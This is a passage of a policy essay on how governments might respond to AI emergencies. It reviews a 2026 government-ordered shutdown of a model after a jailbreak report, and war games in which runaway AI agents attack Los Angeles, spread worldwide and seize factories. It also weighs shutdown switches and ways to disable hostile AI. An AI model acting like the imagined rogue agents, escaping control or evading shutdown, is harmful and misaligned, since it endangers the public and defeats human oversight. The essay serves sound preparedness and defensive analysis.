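Officials who rushed this order would not necessarily rush a bombing. As with covert sabotage, weaker evidence can justify an action that does less harm, and a three-week shutdown that kills nobody does much less harm than a war. Suppose the shutdown does a harm of 1 on the earlier scale and, if the threat is real, has a 50 per cent chance of averting a loss of 20. It is then worthwhile if the chance that the threat is real is more than 10 per cent.

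Anthropic's main objection, however, was about the chance that the shutdown would work. If hackers could get the same help from other models, removing Fable would prevent very little. If the shutdown has a 5 per cent chance of working instead of 50, it is barely worthwhile even when the threat is certain. Officials could have tested whether other models gave the same help by trying Amazon's prompts on a few public ones, which would probably have taken hours. An official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but did not say whether it ran them before sending the letter. A president considering a strike should also ask whether the rival could do the same damage with another system that the bombs would miss.

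A military order would be very different in other ways. Anthropic obeyed, sent engineers to Washington and had no means of responding with force. A foreign government might refuse to comply or send anyone to talk, and it might retaliate. A runaway AI could not negotiate through a company's staff. The armed forces also have lawyers, planners and a chain of command that could slow an attack, though these safeguards would matter less if the president was determined to act.

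In this episode, a remark on an unrelated call reached a cabinet secretary within hours, and a little over a day later the government had forced a product off the market worldwide. Officials and the company then argued about whether anyone had explained the threat. Washington and Beijing could misunderstand each other just as badly, since these two sides were in the same country, spoke the same language and could reach each other by phone.

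Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress, told Nolan that the shutdown could also discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". A president will need companies to report problems early, but they will hesitate to do so if they expect an order to shut down within 90 minutes.

### Another October 1962?

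Some people who work on AI policy expect a president's AI emergency to resemble the Cuban missile crisis, with about fifteen advisers, a couple of weeks to act, poor information and no time to build new institutions. They conclude that the government should prepare a rough interim deal with China that relies on satellites, spies, inspectors and export records already in place, and leave more elaborate verification for later.

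The practical advice seems sound, since a president can only use what exists on the day. But the comparison with Kennedy may be too optimistic. His photographs showed what the threat was and where, while a picture of a data centre shows neither what the AI can do nor whether copies exist elsewhere. He had six days of secrecy, whereas in June 2026 several companies knew about the jailbreak before the president's advisers did, and the public lost access to Fable the day after Jassy's call. Kennedy was also dealing with one man who could order the ships to turn round, and there may be nobody who can give that order if an AI is acting on its own.

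The missile crisis also looks reassuring partly because it ended well, and luck contributed to that outcome. A president who imitates Kennedy's patience might be less fortunate.

### Steps that buy time

A president told to act by midnight should first ask where the deadline comes from. The rival might be planning to move its AI system at midnight, the bombers might need darkness, or someone might want an answer before the morning news. The threat sets only the first of these deadlines. The president should also ask what options would remain after midnight. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many remained even after some of the missiles were ready.

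Protecting critical systems gives a president more time to decide. Engineers can disconnect power stations, water plants and military systems from outside networks, or switch them to manual control, before anyone knows who is attacking. This is worth doing in almost any case, though some hospitals and factories would suffer if it lasted for weeks.

Within the United States, the president can ask laboratories to pause their most capable models and keep all their records. The order should include the evidence behind it and a contact for the company, and it should expire after, say, 72 hours unless officials renew it. The June order didn't make clear how it could be lifted, and the two sides took 19 days to work that out. With an expiry date, officials would have to look at the evidence again after they had had some sleep.

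Against a foreign rival, the closest equivalent to Kennedy's blockade might be to stop shipments of AI chips to it. That would slow the growth of the rival's computing power and keep open the option of a later strike. It would do nothing about the chips the rival already has, just as the blockade did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. The rival might also start moving its models to safer places.

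Putting forces on alert is riskier. It lets the United States strike sooner, but the rival can see the alert and may conclude that it has less time too. Holsti's point about delay suggests that a president should combine any alert with a direct message to the rival's leader, saying what the alert is for and what the United States is not about to do.

The advisers need to sleep. In a 2000 study, Williamson and Feyer found that after 17 to 19 hours awake, people did as badly on some tests as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, the legal driving limit in many countries. Officials woken at three in the morning would reach that point by the evening of the first day. Each principal should have a deputy with the same clearances who can take over for a night, and the group should agree in advance who may tell an exhausted colleague, or the president, to go to bed.

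## What officials chose in rehearsals

When officials rehearse an AI emergency, one of the first things they propose is disconnecting power stations from outside networks, which can give a president more time. These rehearsals are fairly good evidence of which questions slow experienced people down, but weaker evidence of what a president would order.

### How the "Day After" games work

RAND runs the largest series of these rehearsals. Rich Girven, one of its researchers, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND now puts the total number of sessions in the hundreds. The format comes from games about nuclear weapons that RAND designed in the 1990s.

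Ten to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee for two hours, with no preparation. A RAND facilitator plays the national security advisor and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present, and answers their questions. They discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, then recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse. The players make a new recommendation and look back at their first one. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

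Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then identify the judgements the advice depended on, the abilities the players wished the government had, and the plans they wished somebody had already written.

### Robot Insurgency: who did this?

In the spring of 2025, four groups played Robot Insurgency, the scenario in which 26 people die in Los Angeles. All four spent much of the first turn on the question of who was responsible. Smith and colleagues report that the players would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved quickly to stop China from acting elsewhere, above all in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition against terrorists, preferably one that included China, and they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks against a runaway AI.

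A government can't easily try one of these and then switch. If American ships are heading for the Taiwan Strait, Beijing is unlikely to let American engineers examine its networks. If Washington first gives Beijing a list of infected systems and China turns out to be the attacker, Washington will have told it which attacks worked.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how sure a president would need to be. Suppose the government has already protected its networks and is deciding whether to go further. Mobilising against China gains 20 if China is responsible and loses 60 if it isn't. Asking Beijing for help gains 20 if China isn't responsible and loses 20 if it is. If q is the probability that China did it, the expected gains are

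mobilising: 20q − 60(1 − q) = 80q − 60

asking for help: 20(1 − q) − 20q = 20 − 40q

Mobilising is worthwhile only if q is above 75 per cent, and asking for help only if q is below 50 per cent. Between 50 and 75 per cent, the government should keep investigating and do neither yet.

The players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said that if they couldn't tell, they would favour more aggressive action and do more to prevent another attack, even if that was disruptive. Suppose the right response would also avert a second attack that would do 20 units of harm. Each correct choice then gains 40 instead of 20. Mobilising is now worthwhile if the odds are above 60 per cent, so a president who puts them at 65 per cent has a reason to mobilise, even though they have learned nothing new about the attacker.

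But fear of another attack also makes asking for help more valuable, because a runaway AI could attack again too. With these numbers, asking for help is better below 62.5 per cent, mobilising is better above it, and waiting is no longer best at any level. The fear is therefore a reason to act sooner, but a reason for aggression only if the evidence already points to China. The players seem to have leaned towards aggression more than this reasoning supports.

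### What the players would do in any case

The players' no-regret options were to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that an attacker might have taken over, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless cars.

They were much less sure that the government could do these things. Every group questioned whether the United States could shut down machines on a large scale, and the players wanted to know which ones were most at risk so that they could shut down only those. Nobody had a list of what to unplug first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of 16 critical sectors. These sectors include food, health care and commercial buildings and cover much of the economy, but the list doesn't identify specific equipment to disconnect, such as a particular pumping station.

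Private companies own most of the machines, and foreign companies made many of them. Some players suggested building shutdown switches into the machines' hardware, since an attacker who controls a robot's software could disable a software switch. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. Attackers would also have reason to steal a switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city.

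The name "no-regret" slightly overstates how safe these measures are. Isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital that keeps its records there, and the players asked for estimates of such side effects. The name is most accurate when the owner has a tested manual backup.

### Robot Insurgency: fighting the AI and calling Beijing

In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread around the world and are taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. A week is an optimistic estimate of how long it would take to trace the attack, since even the Hugging Face break-in took nine days.

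All four groups wanted to attack the AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which burn out electronics. All four also wanted a back channel to Beijing that the two governments had set up and used before the crisis.

These two wishes are connected because some copies of the AI would be running on Chinese computers, and an American attack on those computers without China's agreement would be an attack on China. The surest way to produce an electromagnetic pulse over a large region is to explode a nuclear weapon high above it, and Chinese officers could easily mistake that for the start of a nuclear war.

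The players also wanted to deter other states, including China, from taking advantage of the chaos. But the forces that would deter China could also make it doubt a request for help.

In every group, at least some players wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. The players also wanted to capture copies of the hostile agents and study them, perhaps with the laboratories' help. If one of those laboratories had built the agents, the government would be relying on a suspect for its defence, but the laboratory's staff would also know the most about the system.

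The report doesn't publish votes, but it often says how many groups raised a point:

| What players wanted | Groups |
|---|---|
| A means of attacking the runaway AI | 4 of 4 |
| A back channel to Beijing | 4 of 4 |
| The ability to shut down selected machines | 4 of 4 |
| Backups for critical infrastructure | 4 of 4 |
| A plan for informing the public | 2 of 4 |
| Communications the AI could not compromise | 1 of 4 |

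The last row is the most worrying. Every group's plans depended on reaching companies, allies and foreign governments, but only one group is on record as noticing that the AI had probably compromised the phone and data networks they would use.

The two groups that discussed the public disagreed about what to ask of it. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

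### Two Moonshots: advice follows belief

In the Two Moonshots scenario, China starts a $200 billion AGI programme, and an American company then says it has reached AGI first. No attack has occurred. Over six runs, Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended heavily on what they already believed about AGI.

Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. They also took more seriously options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up. To speed America up, players often suggested investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data. Those who worried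 more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

A player could believe both that the winner takes everything and that the technology might escape its makers' control. That player has the hardest choice, because racing raises the risk of an escape and holding back raises the risk that a rival wins. The published summary doesn't include what such players recommended.

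The exercise doesn't establish that the beliefs caused the advice, because RAND didn't assign beliefs at random, and a player who already distrusts China may find the idea of a lasting advantage more convincing. Still, a president could learn a lot by asking each adviser, before anyone discusses a strike, how long the winner's lead would last. The players wanted the government to be able to answer that question quickly and to check the technical claims behind China's timetable and the company's announcement.

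In the six runs of Cyber Surprise, another RAND scenario, the players favoured stealing or disrupting a Chinese model. Both are milder than bombing, but it is hard to do both, because theft requires undetected access to the rival's network and sabotage gives the rival a reason to look for intruders. Trying theft first seems better if there is time, since it would also show what the model can do.

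The players had different priorities when the danger was biological. Shenk and colleagues report that in the ten sessions of Viral Uplift, in which an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic, their first priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. Doctors can notice the illness a new virus causes, and laboratories can test for the virus, but no agency has a comparable test for a dangerous AI that hasn't yet done any harm.

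### Retaliating before the evidence is in

Three games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested how long officials would wait to learn who was behind an attack. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes how experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played the Principals Committee after a deadly cyberattack. The attackers were states, with no runaway AI involved.

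In the Russian game, millions of people lost heating in winter and a few died. One private security firm blamed the Russian government, another blamed independent hackers, and the intelligence agencies had not yet reached a judgement. Some players wanted to accuse Russia and start retaliating anyway. "We should be willing to jump the gun", one said. Others thought they could do little until they knew more, and worried about how to justify force to allies.

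In the Chinese game, somebody poisoned a water supply in Chicago while China was quarantining Taiwan. The agencies had low confidence that China was responsible, but its moves against Taiwan seemed to convince many players that it was. The transcript mentions Taiwan 50 times and Chicago 11 times. If an unexplained AI attack came during a crisis with China, officials could likewise conclude that China was behind it, whether or not the two were connected.

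In the Iranian game, the agencies said with high confidence that Iran had destroyed the Hoover Dam and killed thousands. The players wanted immediate military strikes. They used the word "kinetic", military jargon for physical force, 20 times, compared with six times in the Chinese game and twice in the Russian one.

Officials may have been more willing to fight Iran for reasons other than better attribution. The Iranian attack also killed far more people, and Iran is much weaker than Russia or China. The researchers changed all three factors at once and say they would like to test them separately.

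The players who wanted to act early also had an advantage they would lack in a real crisis. CSIS had written each game around an attack by a hostile state, so any guess that a state was responsible would be correct. In Robot Insurgency, a group that had retaliated against China in the first turn would have learned in the second that it had attacked the wrong country and now needed China's help.

Most of the CSIS players said the attacker's intent didn't matter. They cared about the damage and about changing the enemy's calculations. RAND's players, who faced an AI, very much wanted to know whether the attack was an accident and what the AI was after. Both positions make sense, because a government can be punished into stopping even if nobody knows exactly why it attacked, but there may be no way to punish an AI whose aims are unknown.

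The CSIS games also suggest why a president might choose bombs even when sabotage would work better. One player wanted a response the public could see: "You do anything cyber? Covert? Nobody's gonna know about it." Players with cyber expertise added that cyberattacks are rarely ready to use and would take weeks to prepare, which disappointed colleagues who had assumed otherwise. So the option the Cyber Surprise players preferred, taking or disrupting a model, may be realistic only if intelligence agencies already have access to the right networks.

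### Ministers in Europe

In exercises that RAND published in July 2026, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a slower emergency. Each session had 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had funded and promoted, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safety limits. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but once copies of the second model had spread widely, it had nobody to pressure.

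The officials argued about whether they faced a national crisis or a police matter that was worse than usual. They concluded that governments should agree in advance on what counts as a crisis. They also could not independently judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they had to rely on its developer, which had strong reasons to reassure them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong model.

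A president could have the same difficulty with an American laboratory that the government had publicly championed. The officials did see one benefit in such ties, since a government can attach conditions to its money and contracts. An obvious condition would require the laboratory to hand over test results and records in an emergency.

The officials also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. They found that giving specific advice to the people most exposed was more useful than warning the public broadly or saying nothing.

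### Canada's day of scenarios

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry met in Ottawa at a workshop run by the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises their discussion of several imagined versions of 2030. The participants did not play roles or make decisions, so the workshop is evidence of what they expected and feared.

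The participants worried most about first strikes when only the United States controlled a superintelligence. Several named nuclear war as the main risk, and one thought a rival might start it to limit American dominance before the gap grew too large. The participants also stressed that other countries might attack because they believed a superintelligence existed, even if it didn't: "the perception is the most important thing". They also considered that the owner might pretend to destroy its system and secretly keep using it, which would make even a surrender hard to believe.

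When the same technology belonged to China, some participants called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody named a benefit. Some trusted the United States more because it was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, one participant suggested hoping that Canada would be on America's good side. Chinese officials would presumably rank the two cases the other way round, and Schelling's spiral begins when each side regards its own system as a safeguard and the other's as an emergency.

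The participants considered stopping a runaway superintelligence with electromagnetic pulse attacks on electronics worldwide. Some of RAND's players had considered smaller attacks of this kind. The participants recognised that a worldwide attack would cause mass starvation and destroy much of the world's knowledge, and some preferred to try asking the AI what it wanted.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide the possible policies into "no regrets" actions, useful in most futures, and "necessary bets", needed in only one or two. The first list includes emergency plans shared between countries, protection for whistleblowers, and offline stores of knowledge in case governments have to switch off the internet. The second includes a treaty that could halt work on superintelligence, and agreed rules for sabotage and retaliation. They argue that the stakes are high enough to start on both lists now, instead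 of following the usual approach of carrying out the first and only preparing the second.

That can't be right for every bet, because some of them conflict. One is to adopt AI rapidly, with fewer regulatory obstacles, in case the technology stalls, while another is to set international limits on how much of society AI runs, in case it keeps advancing. A better test might be whether a government can reverse the bet. Removing AI from the power grid, for example, would be harder than shelving a draft treaty.

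### A game against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in, members of two US House committees played a game at CSIS. In the game, which CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes, the members played the US government in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past operations played the Chinese government.

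Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI software that schedules cargo. A side won a target if it placed at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The legislators spread their defences widely, while the AI concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. The AI then targeted the software and computer services that shipping companies rely on, and finally the data used to decide where to send cargo.

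The rules help explain why the AI did well. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on each of the ten targets. An attacker who can see this needs only six tokens to win a target, so it can win five. The defender could defend fewer targets more heavily, but would have to choose which ones to leave open. Officials protecting a country against an unknown AI would face the same choice, which is harder to avoid when they have to allocate tokens than in an open discussion.

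The game was about defence and its players were legislators, so it is weak evidence of whether a president would order a strike. But it shows how an opponent could exploit the president's uncertainty. The imagined Chinese attacks were meant to delay American forces and keep senior officials busy working out whether a war had started.

### Intelligence Rising

In an older game, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies over several imagined years of AI development. A crisis can grow out of the players' own earlier choices, whereas in RAND's games it happens regardless of them. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. They reported that races between teams tended to make the game's world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements, but these were fragile, and teams were repeatedly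 tempted to steal a rival's technology.

These findings rest largely on the organisers' recollections, and people remember dramatic games better than dull ones. But they match Two Moonshots in one respect: players often want an agreement but find it hard to trust one.

### How far to trust the results

Most of the players in RAND's four Robot Insurgency groups were analysts, not officials. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, ten were current or former government staff, and seven were current or former principals. One group had 11 analysts and one official, while another consisted entirely of current and former officials. RAND doesn't report the officials' recommendations separately, so outside readers can't tell whether their advice differed from the analysts'.

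Agreement among four groups is weaker evidence than it seems. If only half of all such groups would ask for a back channel to Beijing, four groups chosen at random would all ask for one about 6 per cent of the time. These groups also weren't independent, since they heard the same briefing and discussed options supplied by the same designers. If those options already included a back channel, the groups' agreement would be even weaker evidence.

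The players could also ask for everything they wanted at once, because they didn't have to work within a budget, deal with Congress, or explain to a hospital why its records were offline. In a two-hour game they could request both a counterattack and better relations with Beijing, but in a real crisis the counterattack might ruin the chance of better relations.

The people who write a scenario decide how dangerous the AI is. Robot Insurgency assumes that AI agents can spread through the world's networks and take over factories, so it can't show that this is likely. RAND's funders for the work include Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported research on AI catastrophes. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no sign that they did. But a sceptic might have written a scenario in which the alarm turned out to be false, and it would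 be useful to know how many groups would have ordered a bombing before they found that out.

Girven fairly describes the purpose of rehearsals as "not prediction but preparedness", though they have sometimes predicted well. In September 1964 senior American officials, including McGeorge Bundy and Curtis LeMay, took part in a war game called Sigma II, in which bombing failed to make North Vietnam give way. The United States began a long bombing campaign the next year, and it failed too. In 2019 an American exercise about a flu pandemic, Crimson Contagion, showed that agencies were confused about who was in charge, months before COVID-19 caused the same confusion. In both cases the government did too little with the warning.

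### Plans worth writing now

The best-supported plan is an order for the first hours that doesn't depend on who is attacking. RAND's groups all wanted one, but none had the details. It would name the plants and networks to disconnect first, the person at each who can do it, how long each site can run by hand, and what harm disconnecting it would cause. Owners would have to practise the plan, because a manual backup that nobody has used for ten years may not work.

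Next, the government needs a technical team that can examine an unfamiliar AI within hours. The team would need specialists from several laboratories, with security clearances and legal permission to look at one another's records, so that no company investigates itself alone. Players in the RAND and European exercises all found that the government lacked this ability. After the June 2026 shutdown, companies may also want a written promise about what will happen to them if they report a problem.

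Washington could also prepare a first message to Beijing that it could send before anyone knows who is responsible. The message might say that the United States is under attack and has not yet decided who is to blame, list the military steps the United States is not taking, and ask whether China is under attack too. It should leave out technical details, in case China is the attacker. This would keep both the joint response and the military one possible. The two governments would need a channel whose equipment doesn't depend on the public internet, and they would need to test it regularly.

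A counterattack plan should start with what the government can do at home, such as isolating an infected data centre with its owner's help. Any action against computers abroad should wait until the host government agrees, or at least until the president makes a decision that treats such action as an attack on that country. Electromagnetic weapons should be the last option, if the plan includes them at all.

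The agreed thresholds the Europeans suggested would save officials time arguing, but an opponent who learned of them could stay just below them. If the rule were that two failed power grids make a national emergency, for example, the opponent could stop after disabling one. A threshold that requires the principals to meet is safer than one that commits them to retaliate.

The exercises are much less useful for predicting how officials would respond to a plan to bomb a rival's data centres. The published reports don't record how many players would have recommended it, or how sure they would have needed to be. Researchers could find out by running more games. Smith and colleagues want to rerun Robot Insurgency with some groups able to trace the attack quickly. RAND could go further and tell ten groups that there is a 40 per cent chance that China is responsible, and another ten that the chance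 is 80 per cent, keeping everything else the same. Each player would write down a recommendation before the discussion, and a former senior official playing the president would have to sign an order at the end. Twenty groups would reveal only large differences, but RAND ran more than twice that many sessions in about a year.
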